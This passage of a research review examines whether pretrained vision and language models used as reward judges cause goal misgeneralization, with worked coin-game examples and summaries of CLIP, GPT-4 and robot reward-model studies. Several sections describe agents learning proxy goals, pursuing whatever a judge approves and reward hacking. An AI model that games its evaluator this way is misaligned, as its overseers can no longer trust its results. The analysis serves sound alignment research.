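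When the agent misses the coin and the judge disapproves, the agent has scored poorly on the reward it was trained on. Langosco and colleagues treat this poor score as what distinguishes misgeneralization from misspecification, where the agent scores highly on its training reward. The skill probes then show whether the agent could have reached the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can be present at once. For example, a judge might reward standing beside the coin, and the agent might learn to run to the wall. On a probe, the agent would then do neither what the designer intended nor what the judge rewards.

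The remaining case, in which the agent misses the coin and the judge still rewards it, is the hardest to interpret. Langosco and colleagues' rule would classify this as misspecification, because the agent scores highly on the reward. But two different training histories can lead to it. In one, the agent sometimes jumped over the coin during training and touched the wall, the judge rewarded it, and the agent learned to reach the wall with or without the coin. In the other, every training attempt that reached the wall also touched the coin, so the judge never rewarded a wrong outcome. The agent still learned to run to the wall, and the judge made its first mistake on the probe, where the final frame looked like a success.

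To tell a bad reward from a badly learned goal, experimenters need recordings of the agent's attempts (rollouts) from the whole of training, each with the judge's verdict and the true outcome. Rollouts from the finished agent aren't enough, because an agent abandons many of the things it tries early on, and a false reward in the first tenth of training may have determined which goal it learned without ever occurring again. The most useful figure is the share of wrong outcomes that the judge approved, broken down by type of outcome and stage of training. Overall accuracy can hide these errors, because a judge that is right about thousands of falls into pits can still be wrong about every run to the wall.

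Finding false positives in the recordings doesn't prove that they caused the failure. If agents in the true-reward arm, trained on the same levels, run to the wall just as often, the judge's mistakes weren't necessary for the failure. If those agents go to the coin, and the judge-trained agents' recordings are full of rewarded runs to the wall, there is strong evidence that the judge's mistakes caused the failure.

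A clean set of recordings also has limits. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives two theorems about systems that learn to give whatever answer their evaluator would accept. Both concern "robustly capable" systems, which act optimally under every change in their environment. By Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable system will learn to give such answers if the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the pattern of those mistakes can be learned. By Theorem 5.2, training may produce such a system even if the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, provided the training method does not favor some robustly capable systems over others.

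For the coin game, this adds a third candidate, an agent that pursues whatever the judge would approve. To distinguish it from an agent that runs to the wall, the experimenters need probes on which the judge rejects the wall and approves something else, such as standing beside a picture of a coin. The theorems assume ideal agents, and a small network trained on a platform game may be far too weak to model its judge. Pursuing the judge's approval is more plausible for a large model that already knows a lot about how judges behave.

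### Why a frozen judge can still give a changing reward

Freezing a judge guarantees that the same input gets the same score. The average accuracy of those scores still depends on which inputs the judge receives, and moving the coins changes the inputs. If the judge often misses coins on busy ledges, training on varied levels would break the link between coin and wall, as intended, but would also make the reward less accurate.

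Rocamonde and colleagues measured reward quality in a way that makes this dependence explicit. For tasks in which each state is either a success or not, their measure, called EPIC distance, comes down to

D = √(1 − ρ) / √2,

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's reward and the true reward over a chosen collection of states. A perfect judge has a distance of 0. The collection of states is part of the definition, so one frozen judge can have a small distance on the narrow levels and a large one on the varied levels.

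The look of the scene also affected CLIP's reward in a simpler task than kneeling, in which a car has to get to the top of a hill. With the original plain graphics, the reward was highest in roughly the right place, but it was so irregular elsewhere that the team could not train a successful agent. After they added realistic textures, agents succeeded every time under most settings of the method.

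Changing the camera view can change the reward for identical behaviour. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) compares two camera views of the same simulated robot attempts. Switching to the second view changed the reward by 18.5 percent for the ReWiND model and by 3.2 percent for DiTaR, the paper's own model. In a separate example, zooming the camera lowered one model's reward for much of the attempt and raised another's.

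How much harm such errors do depends on their pattern. Suppose the judge misses a fraction a of real successes and wrongly approves a fraction b of failures, whatever the level and however the agent behaves. An agent with true success rate p then earns an average reward of

(1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = b + (1 − a − b)p.

As long as a + b is less than 1, this rises with p, so the judge still ranks agents correctly and its errors only make learning slower and noisier. Errors that depend on what the agent does can make the ranking wrong. If the judge approves 70 percent of real pickups in the middle of a level but 80 percent of runs to the wall that skip the coin, running to the wall earns more reward.

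The size of the harm is hard to predict from the judge's accuracy alone. Rocamonde and colleagues used four CLIP models of different sizes as rewards for training an agent to kneel. EPIC distance improved smoothly with model size, but only the largest model's reward produced an agent that could kneel. A modest loss of accuracy on varied levels might therefore have almost no effect on the agent's performance, or it might ruin it almost completely.

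### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. They give the share of held-out levels in which each arm's agents collected the coin, according to the game program.

| Training levels | True reward | Judge's reward | Cost of using the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 30% | 28% | 2 points |
| Varied | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| Gain from variety | 60 points | 37 points | 23 points |

With the true reward, moving the coins in training adds 60 points. Since the reward was right in both of those arms, most of the failure in the narrow one looks like goal misgeneralization, provided the agents had the skill to reach the coins. With the judge, the same change adds only 37 points. The difference is

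(90 − 30) − (65 − 28) = 23 points.

The results suggest that variety corrected the agent's goal in both cases, but that the judge was less accurate on the varied levels, which reduced the benefit. Without the true-reward arms, the experiment would have shown only the rise from 28 to 65 percent. The researchers might then have concluded that variety only partly corrects misgeneralization, even though it corrects most of it when the reward is accurate.

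The 2-point gap between the two narrow arms is weak evidence that the judge is accurate there. If an agent that ignores coins hits one by accident in 28 percent of the test levels, both arms score close to that floor, so even a very inaccurate judge could hardly have lowered the score.

Before blaming the reward for the 23 points, the experimenters should check the training rollouts for errors by the judge. Suppose the judge was wrong about 3 percent of attempts on the narrow levels and 20 percent on the varied ones, and most of the extra errors were approvals of runs that skipped the coin. That would support the view that the judge's errors were responsible. If the error rates were 3 and 4 percent, and the errors weren't concentrated in any type of outcome, that explanation would look doubtful, and the experimenters should check whether the rewards differed in timing or scale.

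A lack of skill could also explain the gap. The judge-trained agents in the varied arm failed 35 of every 100 test attempts. If 25 of those failures ended in a pit on the way to the coin, the agents were mostly heading for the right place and lacked practice. A noisy reward can cause this by slowing learning, so the judge may still be the cause, but it would not have taught them a wrong goal. Longer training might close the gap. If the agents cleared every obstacle and ran past the coin in 30 of the 35 failures, more training on the same reward could make the problem worse.

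The difference could also be due to chance, which is a bigger risk here than in a simple comparison because the errors of four arms add up. With five runs per arm and a standard deviation of 15 points between runs, each arm's average has a standard error of about 6.7 points. The 23-point difference has a standard error of twice that, about 13 points, so its 95 percent interval includes zero. With twenty runs per arm, the standard error of the difference falls to about 6.7 points, and the result is fairly secure. Few teams train eighty agents for one comparison, so a difference of this size will often be only suggestive.

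A fifth arm could show whether the judge's errors lowered success because of how frequent they were or because of where they occurred. It would train on the varied levels with the true reward, but randomly flip yes to no and no to yes at the rates at which the judge made each mistake. If success fell from 90 to about 65 percent, the error rates would be enough to explain the loss. If it stayed near 90 percent, the harm would have come from where the errors occurred, for instance on runs to the wall.

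If the true-reward arms had scored 30 percent after training on narrow levels and 35 percent after training on varied ones, variety would have done little even with a perfect reward, and we would have no reason to expect a better judge to help. If they had scored 90 percent with either set of training levels, while the judge's arms scored 28 and 65, the narrow levels would have been good enough to teach the right goal, and the cause of the failure in the judge's narrow arm would have to be its reward.

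### What the probes leave open

None of this identifies the agent's goal uniquely. Researchers who try to infer a reward function from behaviour or comparisons have long faced the same problem. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that there is no need to choose between reward functions that lead to the same result in the application at hand. But an agent that will meet new environments may well reach one where the results differ.

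Knowing the goal would not be enough to predict behaviour either, because behaviour also depends on the agent's beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical system that chooses between two treatments and has learned the effects of each exactly. Its owners then want to use it on patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models of the disease fit everything seen so far. For the new patients, the expected benefits of the two treatments are 0.2 and 0.8 under one model, and 0.8 and 0.4 under the other. The system's past behaviour therefore doesn't show which treatment it would choose, even if it always maximises benefit.

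The coin agent has a version of this problem. If it pursues coins but has learned to treat anything halfway along a level as scenery, it would run past a moved coin just as it would if its goal were the wall. Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can sometimes rule out particular choices by an agent in a new situation. They also prove that this is more likely when the new conditions were common in training, whereas probes for misgeneralization deliberately use conditions that were rare or absent.

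As with the permeable wall, the probes also test only the proxies that somebody thought of. The agents that scored 90 percent in the example might be collecting anything round and yellow, and a designer who worried only about walls would have included no yellow fruit. A partial remedy is to run the search for high-regret levels that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used in training on the finished agent, with the true reward. The search can find only levels that the level generator can build.

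## What happened when pretrained rewards were tried on known cases of goal misgeneralization?

Researchers have run parts of this experiment in the coin and maze games, where agents trained on the game's own reward had already misgeneralized. *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2023) used CLIP to guide agents in the coin game and both mazes. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) trained a maze-running mouse on the preferences of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo. Both papers report less misgeneralization, but it isn't clear in either case that the agent learned a better goal because the pretrained model's feedback reflected the intended task.

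### An agent that receives CLIP's score while it acts

Kim and colleagues call their method Adaptive Return-conditioned Policy (ARP). An ARP agent learns by imitation, copying recorded play instead of learning by trial and error. The recordings came from expert agents trained on the game's own reward. For the coin game, the team used 500 recorded attempts, all in levels with the coin at the far right.

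CLIP then scored every frame of the recordings by its similarity to the sentence "The goal is to collect the coin." For each step t, the team added up the scores from that step to the end of the attempt:

R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T.

This sum is the return still to come. The agent's network learned to predict the expert's next action from the recent frames and R_t.

During a test the later frames don't exist yet, so R_t needs a starting value. The team set it to the 90th percentile of the returns in the recordings. CLIP then scores each new frame, and the remaining return falls by that score: R_{t+1} = R_t − r_t. So the agent gets new information at every step about how well the scene matches the sentence.

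If such an agent turns aside to collect a moved coin, it may have learned to pursue coins. Or it may have learned to act so that the remaining return falls as it did in the recordings, in which case what it pursues depends on the sentence and on CLIP. Without the live scores, the same network might run to the wall instead.

Imitation also limits the effect of a bad reward, because ARP treats every recorded action as correct, whatever score CLIP gives it. A bad score can make the network's input uninformative in training or misleading in the test, but it can't teach the agent a behavior that no expert performed. ARP is therefore poorly suited to finding ordinary reward misspecification.

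### The moved coin

Kim and colleagues tested their agents on 1,000 new levels with the coin in random places. They scored each agent's success rate as a percentage of the success rate of an expert trained in the same kind of levels. They mainly compared ARP with InstructRL, an imitation method that has the same kind of network and receives the instruction as text but gets no CLIP scores. With CLIP frozen, ARP did about as well as InstructRL in the training levels and better in the test levels.

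The team also fine-tuned CLIP on the expert recordings by training small added layers while the original weights stayed frozen. One training objective made the score change smoothly and reflect how many steps remained before the goal. Another required that the expert's action be predictable from CLIP's vectors for two successive frames, which should make CLIP less sensitive to backgrounds.

Most versions of the agent were trained to predict the return as well as the action. This extra task made a large difference to Kim and colleagues' scores for the coin game.

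| Version of the agent | Training levels | Moved coin |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP, no return prediction | 90.3% | 56.3% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP, no return prediction | 92.0% | 56.3% |
| Small judge trained from scratch | 77.1% | 62.5% |
| Frozen CLIP | 89.6% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 90.3% | 72.4% |

Without return prediction, a better reward model made no difference, which suggests that the scores had little effect on the network's behavior. The agent still reached 56 percent, probably in part by running into coins by chance. With return prediction, frozen CLIP added 7 points to this rough baseline and fine-tuned CLIP added 16. The agents that used CLIP all scored about 90 percent in the training levels, so general skill is unlikely to explain the gains.

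The comparison between frozen and fine-tuned CLIP is the most informative here, because only the judge changed while the demonstrations, levels and training method stayed the same. The 9-point difference has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so it is probably real, although there were only three runs of each.

It is a little surprising that fine-tuning helped. In the recordings, the coin was always next to the wall, so the same number of steps remained to both. The smoothness objective could have trained CLIP to measure distance to the wall, which would have built the proxy goal into the reward model. A reward model trained from scratch had only these recordings to learn from, and its agent scored 62.5 percent, so pretraining may have helped CLIP keep recognising the coin itself. But the from-scratch model was also smaller, and its agent was weaker even in the training levels, so lower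 skill may account for some of the difference.

### The mazes and the cup

The mazes were much harder. In the cheese maze, the agent with fine-tuned CLIP scored 75.5 percent in training but only 36.1 percent when the cheese was in random places. When the team replaced CLIP with the judge trained from scratch, the training score fell to 18.9 percent, but the test score fell only to 32.5 percent. Much of the test score in this maze therefore probably comes from cheese that lies near the start or along the way, and little of it from CLIP's guidance.

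The best version scored 41.0 percent in the maze where the test makes the agent choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. Kim and colleagues also built a harder variant, which added a red straight line and changed the instruction to ask for the red diagonal line. The text-only baseline, InstructRL, scored 21.2 percent on it, while ARP scored 33.3 percent with frozen CLIP and 38.4 percent with fine-tuned CLIP. An agent that picked one of the three objects at random would be right a third of the time, so if the expert used to scale the scores nearly always succeeded, even the best agent did not do much better than chance.

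Another test used a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a red cup. The cup stood within 80 percent of the table's area in training and in the remaining 20 percent in the test. Frozen CLIP gave no clear benefit over a baseline without text or CLIP scores. Fine-tuning raised the test success rate from 20.4 to 50.9 percent. The team suspects that frozen CLIP helped less here than in the games because grasping needs finer control.

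The cup result is good evidence that the quality of the judge's signal can matter. It is weaker evidence about which goal the arm learned, because the arm had no rival object or place to pursue. An arm that fails to grasp a cup in an unfamiliar position may have learned the right goal but aim poorly.

### Is the goal in the agent or in the judge?

Kim and colleagues checked whether their agents relied on the meaning of the instruction. They replaced it with a sentence about the venue of a machine-learning conference and retrained the agents. Scores fell sharply in the test levels, but also fell in the training levels. The team concludes that the agent depends on CLIP's signal to solve its task. This supports the method but makes it hard to say that the agent itself learned the goal.

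Another test changed the instruction after training. It replaced the coin with a blue gem in a random place and told the agents, "The goal is to collect the blue gem." ARP with frozen CLIP scored 77.1 percent. This is limited evidence that the agent pursues whatever the instruction describes, because InstructRL scored 64.0 percent in the same levels and there was no coin to pursue instead. A better test would put both a coin and a gem in a level and run it once with each instruction.

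The team also compared the networks' internal activity during successful and failed attempts at the same level. They measured how often a moment in one attempt could be matched to a moment in the other and back again. With InstructRL, 35.1 percent of moments matched, against 5.7 percent with fine-tuned ARP, so ARP's internal activity differs much more between success and failure. However, ARP's network receives the remaining return as an input, and that would differ between a success and a failure even if the network had no goal of its own.

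Experimenters could separate the two explanations by putting a trained ARP agent in a level with a moved coin but feeding it the sequence of returns from an ordinary level. If the agent still went to the coin, its network would have learned something about coins that doesn't depend on live scores from the pretrained model. If it ran to the wall, its success with the real scores would come mainly from the combination of agent and pretrained model. That combination may still be useful, provided the pretrained model is available and accurate wherever the agent has to work.

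An earlier Minecraft agent gives some reason to doubt that agents easily acquire the knowledge in a pretrained reward model. *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) describes how Fan and colleagues trained this agent by reinforcement learning on 12 tasks, with rewards from MineCLIP, a relative of CLIP trained on Minecraft videos. The agent received its instructions as MineCLIP embeddings, yet it failed to generalize to other tasks without further training on MineCLIP's reward. It did not necessarily learn the wrong goal, since new tasks may require new skills.

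### GPT-4 as a critic of the mouse

Nait El Barj and Sautory avoided both complications of ARP. Their mouse learned by reinforcement learning, and during the test it acted without help from the judge. They used the cheese maze again. In training, the cheese could appear only in a region around the corner, and they varied the size of that region up to 10.

For each size, a baseline mouse trained for 75 million steps on the game's own reward, which is 10 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise. A second mouse trained the same way for two thirds of that time. The researchers then paused its training, showed GPT-4 a sample of its attempts written as grids of numbers and lists of coordinates, and asked how the mouse might fail in other settings.

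In 80 percent of these queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the mouse could be confusing the cheese with its location. This result is less impressive because GPT-4 also listed other possible problems. One sample answer has eight of them, including moving walls, larger mazes and fake cheeses. The researchers already knew what was wrong from Langosco and colleagues' work, and they chose which suggestion to follow.

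They then put the mouse in mazes with the cheese in random places and recorded 158 attempts. They formed 1,800 pairs of attempts, each from two mazes of the same size, and had GPT-4 choose between the attempts in each pair. GPT-4 chose the second attempt 56 percent of the time and the first 43 percent, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders and averaged the answers. A separate reward model, which scored each step of an attempt, learned to reproduce these preferences.

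Finally, the mouse went back to its original training mazes, and the reward model replaced the game's reward for the last third of its training. The mouse never trained in a maze with randomly placed cheese, but its new reward had come from 158 attempts in such mazes, so it still received information about the distinguishing environments through the reward.

### Why the method failed at size 1

With the new reward, the mouse scored higher on the test than with the game's reward at seven region sizes (2 to 7, and 9) and the same at three others. The improvement was largest at size 4, and there was none at size 1, where the cheese always lay in the corner. Training scores stayed at the maximum of 10 for every size, so the mice could still get through a maze.

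According to Nait El Barj and Sautory, the improvement occurred because the reward model had learned to penalise a mouse for heading to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. At size 1 the cheese is always in the corner, so the penalty never applies. At size 4 the cheese is often a few squares away, so the penalty can apply.

A sceptic about knowledgeable judges would predict the failure at size 1. The reward model had learned from mazes where the cheese and the corner were in different places, but its rewards could not teach the mouse the difference in mazes where the cheese was in the corner. The test isn't decisive, though, because GPT-4's labels were noisy and the mouse had already spent 50 million steps learning to go to the corner. Brown and Young found in their two-stage mazes that when the targets in both stages share a feature, the agent becomes more attracted to that feature and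 learns less about the second target's other features. At size 1, the corner was such a shared feature. Training a mouse on the reward model from the start would show how much the first stage mattered.

The improvement at the middle sizes also needs explaining, because the game's reward was already correct there, since the agent received it only for getting the cheese. The obvious explanation is that the reward model carried over what it had learned from the randomly placed cheese. Another is that the reward model gave feedback at every step, whereas the game rewarded the agent only when it reached the cheese.

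A third possibility is that the new reward made the mouse wander more. The paper describes its method as encouraging exploration, and a mouse that explores more will come across randomly placed cheese more often, even if it isn't pursuing cheese. The training score would not show this, because the game gives a reward of 10 for the cheese however long the mouse takes to reach it. The mazes with identical walls that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used would help test this, since a mouse that pursues cheese should change its route when only the cheese moves.

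Chance is a less likely explanation. The paper describes one mouse for each reward and region size, which would normally be far too few to rule chance out, but the new reward did better in all seven comparisons that weren't ties. If it made no difference, the probability of that result would be 1 in 128.

### Did GPT-4 matter, or only the new mazes?

GPT-4 was not a very accurate judge. Given 100 attempts, half of them successful, it correctly identified whether the mouse had reached the cheese 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When asked to solve 50 mazes itself, it solved 10 percent, all of them needing three moves or fewer. Nait El Barj and Sautory find this encouraging because it suggests that a model can supervise a task it cannot do. That seems fair, but checking a maze attempt is unusually easy compared with solving the maze, since one can check it by comparing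 the last coordinate with the position of the cheese, while solving it requires finding a route.

The reward model added another approximation. When it produced a clear preference, that preference matched GPT-4's at least 95 percent of the time, but it reproduced only about half of GPT-4's clear preferences. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4, not accuracy, so they can't show how often the mouse received a wrong reward.

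Mixing the two rewards weakened the effect. When the reward model and the game's reward had equal weight, the mouse did no better than the baseline in regions smaller than 4. The authors suggest that the reward model's penalties were too rare and mild to offset the game's reward. The weaker effect fits their explanation of the improvement, but it would also fit the idea that any large change of reward makes the mouse explore.

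The most useful missing comparison would be easy to run. A short program could rank the same 1,800 pairs by whether each mouse reached the cheese, with the rest of the procedure unchanged. If the mouse improved just as much, the benefit would come from the 158 attempts in new mazes, not from anything special about GPT-4. If the mouse improved more, the difference would show how much GPT-4's mistakes had held it back.

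It would also help to train a mouse directly in the mazes with randomly placed cheese. Nait El Barj and Sautory rule this out by assuming that the designer either can't change the training environment or has no reward function for the new one. But in their experiment, the mouse did run in the new mazes and GPT-4 could compare its attempts there, so the designer could have used GPT-4's preferences to train it in those mazes.

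Across its region sizes, this study varies both the reward and the variety of the training mazes, so it comes closer than ARP to the four-arm design. The new reward's advantage shrank in the larger regions, where the baseline mouse increasingly learned to find the cheese without it. But even the largest region was not a fully random maze, and training used the true reward for a long period before switching to GPT-4's.

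### Experiments since 2025

No later experiment seems to have used a frozen pretrained judge in the full four-arm design. Twelve searches of arXiv and two of the wider web found none. The arXiv searches were mostly for work from 2025 onwards and returned results as recent as November 2026. Searches of this size can miss things, especially unpublished work at companies.

Several recent experiments include some parts of such a test. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) compares agents trained on rewards from Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google's vision-language model, with agents trained on ground-truth rewards. In most tasks, Gemini's rewards worked as well as true rewards given at every step. In three Minecraft tasks (milking a cow, shearing a sheep and hunting a cow), they worked much better than true rewards given only rarely, though that advantage may come from the timing of the rewards rather than their accuracy.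 The comparison measures how well agents learn their tasks, but it doesn't show which goal they would pursue if the intended goal and a proxy for it called for different behavior.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an agent that earned more and more reward from a vision-language model while learning to assemble a nut, but never completed the task. The model rewarded failed attempts during training, so the faulty reward can explain the result without goal misgeneralization.

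Other studies test which goal a model learned but don't use a pretrained model as the judge. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), language models were trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The reward came from correct answer labels, and the models learned to favour position A. Further training without the bias reversed this, but unevenly. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that language-model agents rewarded only for their final answer learn to associate superficial cues with particular tools, whether or not the task needs them.

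The closest robot experiment varies labels instead of rewards. In *CAST* (2025), robots learned by imitation, some from ordinary descriptions of recorded behaviour and some with added counterfactual labels that made the instruction matter more. The two groups did about equally well on object-handling tasks when only the relevant objects were present. The added labels helped when the scene also contained distracting objects, because the robot could no longer infer the task from the image alone.

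## How accurate are visual judges when the scene or the task changes?

Moving the coin presents both the agent and the judge with unfamiliar scenes. How much accuracy the judge loses depends on what has changed, such as the wording, the camera angle, the task or the way the agent fails. Many published tests change two or more of these at once.

### Flamingo as a success detector

In 2023, Du and colleagues compared a pretrained judge with detectors built for a single environment. In their method, SuccessVQA, people marked the moment, if any, when the task was complete in each recorded attempt. The researchers cut the recordings into clips of eight frames, one per second, and generally counted a clip as a success if it ended with the task complete. They then fine-tuned Flamingo's visual layers on questions about these clips and kept its language layers frozen.

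They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. If the judge misses a fraction a of successes and wrongly approves a fraction b of failures,

balanced accuracy = 1 − (a + b)/2.

A judge that guesses scores 50 percent, however rare success is.

In one set of tests, people and trained agents followed typed instructions in a simulated house, such as fetching a book from another room. Flamingo and a detector that other researchers had designed for this environment both learned from about 547,000 recorded attempts. On new recordings of familiar tasks, Flamingo scored 83.4 percent and the purpose-built detector scored 80.6. When new agents attempted familiar tasks, both scored about 85 percent. People scored only about 88 percent, because they sometimes disagreed about what counted as success.

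The judges were much less accurate on new tasks. One task required an agent to arrange objects in a square, though the training instructions had mentioned only arcs and triangles. Another required it to hit a candle with a pillow, though no training instruction had used the word "hit". The purpose-built detector's accuracy fell to 49.9 percent, no better than guessing, and Flamingo's fell to 59.3 percent.

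Flamingo was clearly the better judge of new tasks, but it would still have been a poor source of reward for them. If error rates are constant, an agent's average reward rises by 1 − a − b, or twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, as the agent goes from never succeeding to always succeeding. The reward would therefore rise by 70 points when new agents attempted familiar tasks, but by only 19 points on new tasks.

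The tests of familiar tasks included rephrased instructions, so Flamingo could evidently handle some new wording. But the scores combine rephrased instructions with ones it had already seen, so they don't measure how much new wording alone reduces accuracy.

Flamingo also did poorly on unfamiliar videos that people recorded with wearable cameras during everyday activities. After fine-tuning, its balanced accuracy was 99 percent on the training clips but 62 percent on clips from new videos.

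### New viewpoints, extra objects and moved objects

Changes in the look of a scene reduced accuracy less. In another experiment, Du and colleagues trained Flamingo to judge whether a robot arm had inserted or removed a gear. They compared it with smaller networks, one for each task, that their robotics team had tuned. Both learned from a camera at the front of the robot's basket. The researchers then tested them with a camera at the back, or with the front camera and extra objects in the basket. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over three sizes of gear.

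| Judge and task | Front camera | Back camera | Extra objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built, inserting | 98.5% | 60.7% | 81.9% |
| Flamingo, inserting | 95.1% | 90.2% | 94.1% |
| Purpose-built, removing | 98.1% | 70.8% | 93.3% |
| Flamingo, removing | 84.2% | 77.3% | 83.6% |

Flamingo lost far less accuracy than the purpose-built detectors when the camera moved, and almost none when extra objects appeared. The researchers suggest that its broad pretraining helped, which is plausible. But Flamingo was also much larger than the other networks and took video clips as input instead of single frames, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining.

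A judge that loses less accuracy when the scene changes can still be less accurate overall. With extra objects in the basket, the purpose-built detectors were still about 10 points more accurate at judging removals. With the back camera, Flamingo's accuracy on insertions fell by only 5 points, but its error rate doubled from 4.9 to 9.8 percent.

The front-camera test consisted mostly of recordings from the training set, so part of that increase could have come from testing on new recordings. That part is probably small, since Flamingo's accuracy barely changed in the test with extra objects.

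Moving an object is closer to what happens in the coin game, and it can do more harm. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested several learned reward models on eight simulated robot tasks. One was ReWiND, a fairly small model that learns from successful recordings and from the same recordings played partly backwards. It had been trained on a large collection of robot recordings plus five demonstrations of each task. The researchers then moved the objects and the robot's gripper by 40 centimetres, turned the camera by 30 degrees, or changed the objects' colour and size.

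Under the original conditions, ReWiND's ranking of good, partly successful and random attempts correlated with the simulator's at 0.53. The correlation fell to between 0.40 and 0.45 after each change. The average gap between its rewards for successes and failures shrank proportionally much more, from 0.16 to 0.03 or 0.04. A reward model can therefore keep much of its ranking ability while giving nearly the same reward to success and failure.

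The team also used these rewards to train a real robot to open a box. With ReWiND's reward, the robot succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts after 20 minutes of training in the original scene, and in all 20 after 40 minutes. They then changed the scene and trained for 30 minutes with the same reward model. The robot succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts when the box had moved about 5 centimetres, but in none when it had moved about 10 centimetres. It succeeded twice with a new camera angle and never with either of two unfamiliar boxes.

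Xu and colleagues also trained the robot with their own reward, which tracks points on the objects and calculates progress with a short program. With this reward, the robot succeeded between 15 and 20 times in every changed condition. It could therefore learn the changed tasks in the time available, which suggests that the main problem was ReWiND's reward rather than the difficulty of the tasks.

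### Judges trained on many robots

Developers of newer judges have tried to cover more of this variation in training, but large collections of robot recordings contain mostly successes, because people usually make them to show robots what to do. To build RoboReward, Lee and colleagues therefore turned successful recordings into examples of failure. They kept a video and changed its instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became an example of failing to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. Other AI models wrote the new instructions and checked the scores.

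The researchers added real successes and failures from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites run robots and score their attempts. They used the resulting 45,072 examples to fine-tune two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, to score attempts from 1 to 5. They then tested the judges on 2,831 videos with human-checked scores. None of the test task descriptions appeared in training, but the videos came from the same collections as the training data, so this was mainly a test of new tasks on familiar robots.

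The larger RoboReward model's scores were off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.89 for the same model before fine-tuning and 0.81 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Its average error was only 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place recordings but 1.39 on recordings of a two-armed robot. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of all 22 models on one collection of recordings, with an error of 0.40, but its error on another was 1.49. Someone who picks a judge for its overall accuracy could easily get a poor one for a particular robot.

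The manufactured failures seemed to help a great deal. Without them, the smaller RoboReward model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45. On the RoboArena videos, they made almost no difference (the error was 0.81 with them and 0.80 without). Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures come from too few kinds of robot to teach a general judge. However, the failures in the rest of the test were manufactured the same way as those in training, so the result is weaker evidence that RoboReward can recognise a real failure on one of the other robots.

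Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, used recorded failures more directly. They trained another version of Qwen3-VL on over a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. For each frame of a successful recording, the model learned to estimate progress, measured as the fraction of the video that had passed. It also learned to predict when the task was complete. Progress is hard to score in a failed attempt, where the robot may pick up an object and drop it again, so the model also learned to choose the better of two videos, such as a success and a failure at the same task.

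The main test used recordings from three universities, and three of the six robot types (a category that included human hands) were new to the model. The researchers measured two abilities. One was the correlation between estimated progress and time in successful videos. The other was how well the judge ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts, which they measured with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

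They also retrained the model with parts of the method removed.

| Version of Robometer | Progress in successful videos | Ranking of attempts (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress estimates only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and recorded failures | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Smaller network instead of Qwen3-VL | 0.51 | 0.01 |

A τ of 0.64 means that about 82 percent of pairs were in the right order, if there were no ties. RoboReward's two models scored 0.50 and 0.47 on the same recordings. The last row of the table suggests that pretraining helps, since a network without it learned almost nothing useful about ranking from the same kind of data. But that network was also about an eighth of the size, which may explain some of the gap.

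The first three rows show that testing a judge only on successful videos can be misleading. All three versions tracked progress in those videos about equally well, but their ability to rank attempts differed by a factor of two.

Failures from a new source were harder still. On a separate collection of robot failures and corrections, Robometer's τ was 0.44 without further training. Fine-tuning on examples from that collection raised it to 0.80, while plain Qwen3-VL reached only 0.10 with the same fine-tuning. Robometer's improvement is encouraging for anyone who can label some attempts from the new environment. But Liang and colleagues warn that Robometer may still miss rare or subtle failures, and problems that a camera can't see, such as an unstable grip.

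### Failures that look like success

Some of the errors are surprisingly basic. Lee and colleagues give three examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model they used as a judge. In one video, the robot was supposed to open a drawer but never got hold of the handle. The drawer stayed shut, but the model scored the attempt 5 out of 5. In another, the robot opened the drawer, and the model scored the attempt 2 out of 5. In the third, the robot was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel. The video ended with the gripper still holding the monkey above the towel, and the model again gave a 5.

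When the researchers asked the model to describe these videos, it identified the objects correctly but got the decisive events wrong. It described the gripper closing around the handle of the unopened drawer and pulling, and the robot placing the monkey on the towel. Its description of the drawer that did open ended before the robot pulled it. The researchers suggest that the model describes what usually happens in such videos rather than what happens in the one it is shown.

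A judge that infers the usual ending would be especially likely to give a false positive when an agent runs past the coin to the wall, because nearly everything else in that attempt looks like a success.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, looked for this kind of over-generous scoring in three current judges: ReWiND, GPT-5 prompted to score progress through a video, and a fine-tuned vision-language model. They compared each judge's ranking of RoboArena attempts with the ranking implied by people's scores. On pick-and-place tasks, the judges put 72 to 77 percent of pairs of attempts in the same order as people did, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for turning objects and pouring, and to between 52 and 62 percent for using tools.

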